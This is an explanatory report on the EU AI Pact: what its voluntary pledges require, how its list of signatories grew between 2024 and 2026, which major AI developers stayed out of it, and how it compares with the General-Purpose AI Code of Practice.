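# The EU AI Pact after its launch: who signed later, who stayed out and what they pledged

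## What companies sign when they join the AI Pact

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme in which companies promise the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, that they will start preparing for the EU's AI Act before its obligations apply to them. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees parts of the Act, also runs the Pact. Just over a hundred companies signed on 25 September 2024, and more have joined since.

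The AI Pact exists because the AI Act takes effect in stages. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), the European Commission's press release from the day of the signing, lists when its rules would apply. Bans on certain practices would come after six months, duties for general-purpose AI models after twelve months, most other rules after two years, and rules for AI inside already regulated products after three years. (The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays parts of this.) The strictest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or border control. Under the original timetable, a company selling software that screens job applicants therefore had about two years before the Act's main rules for that software would apply. The Commission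 wanted companies to use that time to start complying, which would reduce risks in the meantime and help the AI Office learn where compliance was hard.

### Sixteen months from idea to signature

The Pact was proposed while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. On 24 May 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023) reports that Breton announced a voluntary pact with "all major" AI companies, European or not, after the meeting. The Act looked as if it might take three years to apply in full, and ChatGPT had alarmed EU officials. The main concern at the time was foundation models, large models that can serve many different purposes. Breton told members of the European Parliament that interim rules could contain the "broad outlines" of the Act, and suggested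 labelling AI systems as one element. On the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reuters that the company might leave the European market if it could not comply with the Act. OpenAI later became one of the Pact's first signatories.

Not much happened for six months, until the Commission issued a call for interest in November 2023. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023), a consultancy's briefing for clients, described an ambitious plan in which companies would pledge specific actions and "frontrunner" organisations would publish their pledges first, once the EU had formally adopted the Act. About 550 organisations replied to the call. The Commission planned to hold workshops on a first draft in June and July 2024, but on 8 July Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules struggles* that officials had more urgent work and had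 put everything off to the autumn, with no set timeline.

The delay was shorter than that. On 22 July the Commission published draft pledges, asked for comments by 21 August and set a workshop for 4 September. *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* (Kroet, 2024) reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that some 700 companies had shown interest by 1 August. Companies were friendly but noncommittal at that stage. Cisco's head of EU AI policy, for example, called the firm "supportive" and said it was looking into signing.

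### The network and the pledges

The AI Pact has two parts, which the Commission calls pillars, and joining one is quite different from joining the other. Pillar I is an information network open to companies, charities, academics, civil servants and anyone else with an interest. Members attend webinars about the AI Act and can share their practices with each other and with the AI Office, but they make no promises about their AI systems.

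Pillar II is the set of pledges, which are for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. Roughly, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, a deployer uses one in its work, and many companies do both. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the firm that built the tool is the provider.

Most members of the network have never signed a pledge. In December 2025 the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reported that the Pact had 3,265 companies and organisations, of which a little over 230, about 7 percent, had made pledges. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it belongs to the AI Pact without having made a pledge. The 2024 figures of 550 and 700 don't show how many organisations made pledges either, because they counted expressions of interest.

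### The three core commitments

The AI Office (2024) wrote the pledge text, which is about three pages long. Every signatory makes three core commitments and may choose any number of additional ones from a fixed list, either when signing or later.

The first core commitment is to draw up a strategy for governing AI, which should both "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" and prepare the company to comply with the Act. Most companies presumably intended to use more AI anyway. The second is to map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems that the company provides or deploys in areas the Act would treat as high-risk. A large employer, for example, would need to find out and record which departments use AI to sort applicants or rate staff. It would not have to publish the result or change the systems. The third is to promote AI literacy among staff and others who handle AI systems on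 the company's behalf, taking into account what those people already know and whom the systems affect.

The mapping seems the most useful of the three, because a company cannot prepare for the rules on high-risk systems without knowing which of its systems are high-risk. It is also the only one with its own clause limiting it to what is feasible.

### The additional commitments

Signatories can choose from ten further commitments for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them. Five subjects appear in both lists, and on these the developer usually commits to supplying the means and the deployer to using them.

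| Subject | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Set up processes to find foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of people affected |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems |
| Contact with an AI system | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Tell people they are dealing with AI |
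| AI-generated content, including deepfakes | Give deployers the means to label it | Label it |
| AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Give deployers the means to label it | Label it |
| Machine-detectable marking | Mark generated content, for example with watermarks or metadata | – |
| Data quality | Develop policies for training, validation and test data | – |
| Traceability | Build in logging | – |
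| Instructions | Tell deployers about proper use, limitations and risks | – |
| Risk mitigation | Adopt policies and processes to reduce risks | – |
| Decisions about people | – | Explain decisions that AI prepares, recommends or takes and that harm a person's health, safety or rights |
| Workplace | – | Inform affected workers and their representatives |

One commitment covers decisions about people that AI makes or prepares. If a bank's system recommends refusing a loan and the refusal harms the applicant's rights, the bank would owe the applicant a clear and meaningful explanation, even if an employee made the final decision.

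Under the commitment on text, a website that publishes machine-written election news would label it. A newspaper would not have to label the same article if an editor reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Some of the commitments are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it discloses that it is one, and a researcher can test whether an image carries a watermark. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it has a policy on training data or how good that policy is.

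### What the qualifiers do

All of these additional commitments are qualified. Under the opening clause, organisations "may commit to make best efforts to meet or contribute to meeting" them. The developers' list and the deployers' list each begin with a second condition, "where relevant in light of future obligations, to the extent feasible". Some items add further qualifications. Developers may build logging into "all or certain" systems, and the item on risk mitigation ends by repeating "to the extent feasible".

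Unless a company does nothing at all, it is hard to show that it has clearly breached the commitment to human oversight. Suppose the maker of applicant-screening software signs up to it, and a year later recruiters still have no practical way to override the software's ranking. The company could reply that it made its best efforts and the work is unfinished, that oversight is mainly its customers' job and it contributed, or that a redesign was not yet feasible. Any of these answers would be consistent with the text.

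There are decent reasons to write pledges this way. Companies were promising to meet a law whose technical standards and official guidance were not ready, and a year later signatories were still telling the Commission that they needed both in good time. The AI Office adds that a company's place in the supply chain may prevent it from meeting a commitment. For example, a firm that rents a finished system cannot add logging to it, but it may declare that it intends to contribute as best it can. The AI Office also wanted signatures from organisations with no high-risk systems on the EU market, and these organisations need the qualifier "where relevant". Stricter wording would probably have meant fewer signatures, but with this wording an outsider can learn very little from a signature about what a company will do.

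The European Commission states on its page about the Pact that the pledges "are not legally binding". Wilhelm and Bellon (2024), in *Conformitate timpurie și angajamente proactive*, a guide for a European confederation of data protection officers, add that a signatory faces no legal sanction for falling short but also gets no presumption that it complies with the Act. Once the Act's duties apply, a regulator can therefore treat signatories like any other company.

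Signatories let the AI Office publish their commitments and agree to report on the outcome after twelve months. The pledges last only until the matching provisions of the Act apply.

### The footnote on general-purpose models

The largest limit on the pledges is that they cover AI systems, not general-purpose AI models. In a footnote, the AI Office writes that codes of practice will mostly deal with the requirements on general-purpose models, and that signatories should not include those requirements in their commitments. A general-purpose model is a broadly capable model like those behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, while an AI system is a product built on such a model or on a more specialised one.

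The Pact does not cover the duties that the Act places on makers of general-purpose AI models. This matters little to most signatories, which sell or use software for particular purposes, but it matters a lot to OpenAI or Google. Such a company can pledge under the Pact that its chatbot will identify itself as AI and that its image generator will watermark pictures. Its duties as the maker of the underlying model are instead addressed in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a separate voluntary document. *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Code was about to open for signature.

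The division of labour is sensible, because two overlapping sets of promises about the same models would have been confusing. But Breton proposed the Pact during a scare about foundation models, with the big AI developers in mind, and the version that companies signed leaves the models themselves almost entirely to another document. A large developer's signature is therefore not a promise about how it trains or tests its most powerful models.

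### Did the pledges get weaker?

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who had reported the delay in July, has called the pledges "significantly diluted". Whether that is fair depends on what the pledges are compared with.

The evidence that the pledges were softened after the draft of 22 July 2024 is thin, because it rests on what law firms wrote about the draft at the time. Privacy World, the blog of the firm Squire Patton Boggs, gave the same three core commitments as the final text in nearly the same words, and the same split between developers and deployers. However, its paraphrase of the commitment to map high-risk systems does not include "to the extent feasible". If the AI Office added those words over the summer, it softened the most useful of the core commitments. But a lawyer may have left them out for brevity, as summaries of this kind often omit details. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View*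 (2024), for example, left the mapping out of the core commitments altogether and listed "compliance with the EU rulebook" instead. The topics that the firm listed for the additional pledges (risk assessment, data quality, transparency and human oversight) are all in the September text.

The commitments may also have become broader during drafting. Kroet reported on 1 August that interested organisations would comment on a new draft with a broader scope of commitments, but did not say which earlier version it was being compared with. A draft can add commitments and still soften their wording.

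"Diluted" is a reasonable word for the pledges when they are compared with the Commission's earlier plans. In November 2023 the Commission called for pledges with specific actions. In May 2024 it still expected participants to give details of what they were doing or planning and to report regularly on progress, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Calls on Industry to Commit to the AI Pact*, a post by lawyers at Covington. In September it gave companies a standard list of pledges to choose from, invited them to explain "in general terms" how they meant to carry them out, and asked for one report after a year. In July 2026 the Commission's website still carried the older description, in which the pledges "contain concrete actions" and "include a timeline for their adoption". The September text has no timeline and no place for a company's own actions.

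The Commission says the AI Office drafted the pledges and shared them with stakeholders in the Pact's network, and that the final version reflects their input. This does not contradict Bertuzzi. The network included the companies that were deciding whether to sign, and they had good reason to ask for looser pledges. The Commission has not said who asked for which changes, so the consultation could as easily have weakened the pledges as improved them.

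### The signing

Breton resigned as commissioner on 16 September, nine days before the Commission gathered the first signatories in Brussels, as Hendrix noted in *Thierry Breton Resigns* (2024). About one in seven of the companies that had shown interest signed. Kroet, in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*, quoted OpenAI's head of policy for the region as "proud to support the Pact's core priorities". Google signed too, while Meta, Apple and X stayed out. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission urged all companies to sign but that private companies were entitled to decide for themselves, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

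The European Commission announced that more than half of the first signatories took on additional commitments, including human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of deepfakes. The figure does not distinguish companies that chose one additional commitment from those that chose all the ones open to them. Companies may sign the Pact or add commitments at any time until the AI Act fully applies. If the last parts of the Act start later than planned, the Pact will stay open longer too.

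## How the list grew from 2024 to 2026

The Commission lists the Pact's signatories on a web page in roughly alphabetical order, without dates, so anyone who wants to know when a company joined must compare copies from different days. Three copies, with 125, 193 and 250 names, show that the list doubled between autumn 2024 and July 2026. More than half of that growth came in the first six months.

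### Counting the names

On launch day, 25 September 2024, reporters gave slightly different totals. Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* reported 115 companies. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* reported 116 and noted that the EU was still updating the list, which probably explains the difference. A Commission spokesperson expected more companies to sign over time, according to Euronews (2024).

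The earliest full copy of the list is in *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact*, an undated article from the research institute IRIA. Despite its headline, the article lists 125 names. The copy probably dates from around October 2024, because it includes the French IT company Sopra Steria (2024), which announced its signature on 3 October, but not the American software company SAS, which announced in November that it was joining "more than 130 companies".

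The next copy of the list, the European Commission's *Pacto para la IA*, has 193 names. It is a PDF of the page that the Commission's translation service generated on 5 April 2025. On 15 December 2025, the Commission gave a total of "more than 230" in its article on the Pact's first year. The last copy, the Commission's page as it stood on 29 July 2026, has 250 names.

| Date | Total stated | Names on the list | Source |
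|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 115 or 116 | – | Stieffatre; Silicon Republic |
| About October 2024 | "first 100" | 125 | *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact* |
| November 2024 | more than 130 | – | SAS |
| 5 April 2025 | around 200 | 193 | European Commission |
| 15 December 2025 | more than 230 | – | European Commission |
| 29 July 2026 | more than 230 | 250 | European Commission |

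The Commission's round numbers are a poor guide to how the list changed. In April 2025 it reported "around 200" signatories when there were 193. In July 2026 its page still gave the previous December's figure of "more than 230", above a list of 250 names. The names are better evidence, but the Commission warns that some signatories may not appear on the list immediately.

In an August 2025 update to *Over 100 Companies Sign EU AI Pact*, an article on the website of the AI auditing firm BABL AI, Werner (2024) put the number of signatories much higher, at over 300 "by mid-2025". This figure is almost certainly wrong. Werner gives no source for it, and to fit the Commission's numbers, the list would have had to gain more than 100 names within a few months of April 2025 and then lose dozens of them before December.

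### From eleven a month to fewer than four

Between the 125-name copy and 5 April 2025, the list gained 69 names and lost one, a net gain of 68 in about six months, or roughly 11 a month. The date of that copy is uncertain, but this makes little difference to the rate, since counting from the 115 names on launch day gives about 12 a month.

Over the next sixteen months, to 29 July 2026, the list gained 58 names and again lost one, a net gain of fewer than 4 a month. At the earlier pace, it would have had about 370 names by then.

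The December 2025 figure of "more than 230" allows a rough split of this second period. If it meant between 231 and 239 names, the list's growth slowed twice, first to about 5 names a month from April to December 2025 and then to about 2 a month until July 2026.

In the same December article, the Commission wrote that new signatories "continue to join every week". During the Pact's first six months, between two and three companies had joined in a typical week. Growth then slowed to about one a week on average, with 38 to 46 names added in the 36 weeks before the article. The Commission's description no longer held over the next 32 weeks, when the list grew by at most 19 names.

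### Why fewer companies signed

The Commission's December article doesn't mention a slowdown, let alone explain one. Several explanations are possible, and the dates count against some of them.

Slow updating of the Commission's page can't explain much of the slowdown. If companies had kept signing at a steady 11 a month, about 120 signatories would have been missing from the page, nearly half as many as it listed.

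Another possible explanation is the departure of Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had proposed the Pact. In September 2024, heise's *Preparing for AI Act* raised the question of whether the next Commission would attach much importance to the scheme. But the new Commission took office in December 2024, and the list grew quickly that winter, from a little over 130 names in November to 193 in early April. The Commission's main page about the law, *AI Act*, still presented the Pact as a current initiative in October 2026, although it didn't give a number of signatories.

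The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act may well have discouraged signatures in 2026, because a company with more time to comply has less reason to promise early compliance. But the proposal cannot explain why the pace of signing had already halved before November 2025.

Interest in the AI Act clearly grew much faster than the number of Pact signatories, which only doubled. About 700 organisations had expressed interest in the Pact by August 2024, and the Pact's information network had 3,265 members by December 2025, though these two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The European Commission also counted more than 36,000 views of its seven webinars about the Act.

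The remaining explanation is that the keenest companies signed first and most of the others saw little to gain from signing. That would explain why many signed early and the rest trickled in slowly. With 250 signatories, at least 450 of the 700 organisations that were interested before the launch had not signed, so there were still plenty of candidates. An organisation that mainly wants guidance can get it from the network without signing anything. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, since nobody has surveyed the network members that did not sign, but it fits the timing better than the alternatives.

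Both large and small companies became slower to sign, and the share of large companies among new signatories fell only slightly. Judging by the names, about 20 of the 69 companies that joined by April 2025 were large, well-known businesses, compared with about 13 of the 58 that joined afterwards.

### What one entry stands for

The figure of 3,265 "companies and organisations" from December 2025 counts the network's members, not the signatories. The European Commission's page of key figures, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, lists "3 200+ members" and "230+ voluntary pledgers" separately.

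Some related companies are listed separately, so counting each corporate group once would lower the total of 250 signatories by a handful. Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, and IKEA Group have separate entries. PwC appears twice, through a German and an Italian company. The German AI developer Aleph Alpha also appears twice, under its own name and as IPAI Aleph Alpha Research. Porsche and Scania, which both belong to the Volkswagen group, have separate entries as well.

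An entry may also cover only part of a corporate group. Amazon is listed as "Amazon (Amazon Europe Core)", after one of its European companies, and the Chinese phone maker Honor is listed only as Honor Technologies France. The list doesn't show whether the rest of either group regards itself as bound by the pledges.

Some of the entries that the Commission calls "companies" are not businesses in the ordinary sense. They include the French and British standards bodies, AFNOR and the British Standards Institution, as well as the Spanish technology centre Fundación Cartif, a Greek non-profit called Science For You and a Czech lawyers' association for AI.

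### Two names that disappeared

Chemistree was among the 125 names on the list in autumn 2024 but not among the 193 in April 2025. The AI Solution Group was on the April list but was gone by July 2026. The Commission gives no reason on its page for either removal. The firms may have withdrawn, closed or changed their names. Comparing copies of the list makes a renamed firm look like one departure and one arrival, and misses any company that joined and left between copies.

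Two removals in almost two years is very few. Signatories do not have to renew their pledges, so a company that signed in 2024 and took no further action could still be on the list in 2026. The total is therefore closer to the number of companies that have ever signed than to the number now working on their pledges.

### The joiners of the first six months

Few financial companies were on the list at the start, but the 69 names that appeared by April 2025 included the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the insurers Allianz and Generali. The European Commission had named banking as one of the signatories' sectors at the launch, yet the 125-name copy of the list has no recognisable bank, unless the payment company Mastercard counts as one. Banks and insurers have more to prepare for than most companies because the AI Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk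 uses.

The other group that stood out was large IT service companies, namely Capgemini, Cognizant and NTT DATA's business in Europe and Latin America. They build and run AI systems for other organisations, so their practices can spread to clients that haven't signed the Pact. Other signatories in the same six months included the online marketplace eBay, the Dutch chipmaker NXP, the advertising group Dentsu, the cosmetics company Groupe Rocher and the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky.

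Company announcements are consistent with the order of the copies. Allianz announced in late November 2024 that it had joined, and Kaspersky (2025) did so on 13 January 2025. Like SAS, both are missing from the 125-name copy but appear in the April one. However, an announcement shows only the latest date by which a company can have signed. Sopra Steria, for instance, could have signed at the launch and announced it a week later.

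### The joiners since April 2025

The first large company known to have joined after the April copy is the Indian IT group HCL. HCLTech (2025) announced its signature on 12 May 2025, and the July 2026 list includes HCL Technologies. Most of the other 57 newcomers joined at an unknown date in the sixteen months between the two copies.

They are a mixed group. The larger ones include the Norwegian energy company Equinor, the American network equipment maker Juniper, the Italian IT group Reply, the Portuguese telecoms operator NOS and the Slovenian bank NLB. The ferry company Brittany Ferries is also on the list. Konecta and Intelcia run call centres for other businesses, and Parloa makes AI agents that answer customers' calls, so the commitments to tell people that they are dealing with AI are directly relevant to what these three sell.

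One newcomer, Axon, makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, and the AI Act treats several police uses of AI as high-risk. By signing, Axon promised to identify its high-risk systems, but the list does not show which additional commitments, if any, it chose.

Most of the rest are small consultancies, software firms and start-ups little known outside their fields, such as Abissi, Magpie Projects, Provence.ai and Veraxis AI.

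Some signatories, early and late, earn money from the AI Act. Credo AI, Saidot and Modulos sell software for AI governance. DEKRA and DNV test and certify products, and the British Standards Institution does similar work. The list also includes law firms and management consultancies. A place on the Commission's list is useful advertising for such firms, and their own preparation is a fairly small part of what they have to offer. The total therefore overstates how many organisations signed because they had risky AI systems to bring into compliance, though this is no reason to doubt that these firms keep their pledges.

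### Region, role and sector

The Commission has published percentages only once, in December 2025, when there were a little over 230 signatories. The percentages cover everyone who had signed by then, so they don't show how later signatories differed from the first ones. The numbers in the last column below are approximate and based on a total of 230.

| | Share | Signatories, roughly |
|---|---|---|
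| **Region** | | |
| EU | 63% | 145 |
| United States | 23% | 53 |
| Elsewhere | 14% | 32 |
| **Role** | | |
| Provider and deployer | 63% | 145 |
| Deployer only | 18% | 41 |
| Provider only | 14% | 32 |
| Neither | 5% | 12 |
| **Sector** | | |
| Software, including software as a service | 37% | 85 |
| IT services | 19% | 44 |
| Cloud and telecoms | 13% | 30 |
| Industry and energy | 12% | 28 |
| Other | 19% | 44 |

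More than a third of the signatories came from outside the EU. This makes sense because the AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The group from "elsewhere" presumably includes British, Norwegian and Swiss companies as well as Asian ones such as Samsung, Infosys and Lenovo.

The 5 percent of signatories that were neither providers nor deployers are harder to understand, since almost any office that uses an AI tool counts as a deployer. In its note to the figures, the European Commission writes only that they "fall outside these categories".

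Most signatories were still technology companies, with software, IT services, cloud and telecoms together making up 69 percent. Banks, insurers, hospitals, retailers, recruiters and all others outside technology, industry and energy were grouped under "other", which made up 19 percent. Yet many of the uses that the AI Act regulates most strictly, such as choosing among job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, take place in those businesses. Their software suppliers may have signed, but only 18 percent of signatories used AI without also selling it.

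## The large AI developers that did not sign

Technology companies make up most of the list, but several of the best-known AI developers have never been on it. Meta, Apple, Anthropic (the American developer of the Claude models) and France's Mistral were missing when the Commission presented the first signatories in September 2024. MacDailyNews' *Apple rejects EU’s Artificial Intelligence Pact* (2024), which reprints part of a Politico report, also lists TikTok among the absentees, and ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact* (2024) adds the chipmaker Nvidia and the music service Spotify.

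None of these companies was on the European Commission's list of 29 July 2026, and neither was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. None appears to have announced a signature since.

### What the companies said

Only Meta gave a reason. On 24 September 2024, the day before the signing, a spokesperson told Euractiv that Meta welcomed harmonised EU rules, was focusing on complying with the AI Act and did not rule out joining the Pact later, as Silicon Republic reported. Meta gave other outlets the same statement. *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that the EU risked missing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition.

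Meta's reason isn't very convincing, because the Pact asks for early compliance work, and a company already doing that work could have signed with little extra effort. But signing would also have required Meta to let the AI Office publish its commitments and to report on them a year later. Meta also had little desire to accommodate the EU. That month it was leading a campaign against "fragmented and unpredictable" regulation, and earlier in the year it had paused the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its use of people's data for training.

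Meta's last known position on the AI Pact dates from September 2024, and the company does not seem to have returned to the question in public since. In July 2025 it declined to sign a different document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which some of the press also called a pact. Invezz's *Meta declines to sign EU’s AI pact* (2025) reports this refusal as Meta having "officially declined" to sign the "voluntary AI Pact".

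Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact* reports that Apple told Politico only that it was working directly with the EU authorities. This does not explain why Apple couldn't also sign. It is certain only that Apple did not sign, although headlines claimed it had "rejected" or "snubbed" the Pact. At the time, Apple was also holding back new AI features on the iPhone in Europe, citing regulatory concerns.

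Mistral, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have given any reason for not signing. Some reporters suggested dislike of the law. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) described those three companies as sceptical about the EU's AI rules, and ETCentric repeated TechCrunch's remark that Mistral had been among the AI Act's "fiercest critics". Dislike of the law may be part of the reason, but Mistral still signed the Code of Practice, which exists to help companies comply with it.

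### Were the pledges irrelevant to model developers?

Another possible explanation is that Mistral and Anthropic stayed out because they mainly make AI models, which the EU AI Office (2024) had excluded from the pledges. In support of this, both companies signed the Code of Practice, which does cover models, within weeks of its publication.

But OpenAI was in much the same position and signed the Pact. DIGITIMES also listed two smaller developers of language models, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, among the first signatories. The exclusion of models therefore probably did not make the Pact pointless for such companies.

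Besides their models, Mistral and Anthropic had public chatbots, Le Chat and Claude, by September 2024. A chatbot is an AI system under the Act, so both companies could have taken on the Pact's optional transparency commitments. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Anthropic began adding machine-readable marks to Claude's text and images worldwide in August 2026, after signing a separate EU code on AI-generated content. The Pact's optional commitments had included a similar one two years earlier.

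The core commitments on governance and staff training would also have suited both companies, because they apply to almost any organisation that works with AI.

The exclusion of models therefore cannot by itself explain why Mistral and Anthropic didn't sign. It probably made the Pact less interesting to them, and they may have decided that signing wasn't worth the effort.

### The same companies and the Code of Practice

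In July 2025 the large developers had to decide whether to sign a second voluntary document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, and the Commission published them on 10 July. The transparency chapter includes a form on which companies document their models, and the copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models, and describes how to manage the serious risks these models could pose.

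Companies with a model already on the market had to decide quickly, because the Commission wanted their signatures before 1 August and the Act's duties for such models began on 2 August. OpenAI and Mistral were among the first to commit, the regulatory news service MLex reported. OpenAI made its signature conditional on formal approval of the text in its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, much of which was about data centres, schools and start-up funds. Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability", values it said it had long championed.

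In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google committed to signing but warned that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

This time, Meta openly refused to sign the Code. On 18 July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the Act, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports.

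xAI agreed to sign the Code's chapter on safety and security but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

The Commission published the first 26 signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 1 August 2025 (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). In April 2026 the list had 28 names, not counting xAI. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, after eight little-known organisations had disappeared and one had joined. The page does not explain the removals. All the well-known developers from the April list remained. Apple and Nvidia were on neither version, and neither company seems to have explained why.

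The table compares the Pact's list of 29 July 2026 with the Code's list of 9 September 2026.

| Developer | AI Pact | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed |
| IBM | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Not signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed |
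| xAI | Not signed | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed |
| Apple | Not signed | Not signed |
| Nvidia | Not signed | Not signed |

A company's absence from the Pact did not reliably predict whether it would sign the Code. Of the six large developers that stayed out of the Pact, two signed the whole Code, one signed a single chapter and three signed none of it. Overall, 12 of the Code's 21 signatories are not in the Pact, including the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the software company ServiceNow.

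Signing the Pact looks like a better guide to whether a developer signed the Code, since all seven Pact signatories in the table did. But the table covers only prominent developers, and most of the Pact's 250 signatories have no general-purpose model and so would not need the Code.

Meta refused both documents but did not reject every voluntary EU scheme. On 1 August 2026, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted the EU's code on the transparency of AI-generated content, a subject that overlaps with several of the Pact's optional commitments.

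### Why the Code carries more legal weight

Unlike the Pact, the Code helps a company prove that it is obeying the law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy, and the most advanced developers must also manage systemic risks. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for signatories to show compliance with these duties. A company that has not signed can use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but must show that they are adequate. xAI is now in this position on transparency and copyright.

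The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This matters to a large company because fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

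The Commission also publicly cited Anthropic's commitment to the Code in April 2026, when the two were discussing the company's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in this framework" there was an obligation to assess and mitigate risks, even from a service that might not be offered in Europe (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). The Commission could not use the Pact in this way because its pledges create no legal obligations.

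The difference in legal weight may explain Mistral's and Anthropic's choices better than the exclusion of models does. The Code gave them an easier way to meet duties that were about to apply, whereas the Pact offered mainly publicity and advice. This difference doesn't explain why OpenAI and others signed both, but the Pact required so little of signatories that goodwill towards the Commission could have been reason enough.

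### What the absences mean for the Pact

In the report that MacDailyNews reprinted, Politico's Pieter Haeck and Mathieu Pollet wrote that the Commission's failure to win over some of the leading developers showed how governments still struggled to impose quick controls on AI. They also saw some technology companies becoming less willing to support regulation. Morucci (2024), in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, wrote that the absence of Meta, Apple and Mistral "does not bode well" for the effectiveness of European standards.

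The Commission answered that joining was voluntary and that the Pact helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. It could also note that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed. Once the Act's rules apply, they bind a company whether or not it signed the Pact.

Morucci's conclusion goes too far, because how well the Act works depends on how regulators enforce it, and they can do that whether or not a company has signed the Pact. Some accounts also made the Pact sound stricter than it is. Bustamante, for instance, wrote that signatories would have to prohibit certain biometric systems, such as those that sort people by religion or sexual orientation, but the pledges don't include this. The bans come from the Act, so Meta and Apple gained no freedom to use such systems by staying out of the Pact.

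The Commission's answer that the law will eventually bind everyone also has a weakness, because the Pact was meant for the years before the Act's rules apply, and the Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act. When Breton announced the scheme in 2023, the aim was to bring in "all major" AI companies, and the Pact did not achieve that. More companies signed after the launch, as the Commission had said they would, but the large developers missing at the launch did not.

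The Pact lost fairly little from their absence, though. A signature from Meta or Anthropic would have added a well-known name and a report after twelve months, but nothing about the company's models. The Code covers those, and Anthropic has signed it. Meta has signed neither, so it has made no public commitment under either scheme that outsiders could use to check its preparations for the Act.

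## What signatories promised and what they reported

Companies that sign the AI Pact agree to let the AI Office publish the commitments they have chosen. In July 2026, however, the European Commission's page about the Pact listed only the signatories' names and the pledge text common to all of them. Readers could check whether Airbus or Vodafone had signed, but not how many of the twenty commitments either had made beyond the three core ones.

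The AI Office may have published the individual choices earlier or somewhere else. On the same page, the Commission wrote that companies had been invited to report on their progress at an event on 15 December 2025, "12 months after the publication of their commitments". That would date the publication to about December 2024, nearly three months after the Commission announced the first signatories. It isn't clear what, if anything, the AI Office published then.

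The wording on reporting also softened. In the AI Office's pledge text, signatories "agree" to report after twelve months, but on the Commission's page they "have been invited" to do so. Outsiders mostly have to rely on each company's voluntary disclosures to learn what it promised and did.

### What individual companies promised

OpenAI appears to have promised the minimum. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), it announced that it had signed the three core commitments and mentioned no others. The three concern internal strategy, record-keeping and training, which outsiders can't observe. Several optional commitments, such as those on chatbots and generated images, would have suited OpenAI's products. The company may have added commitments later.

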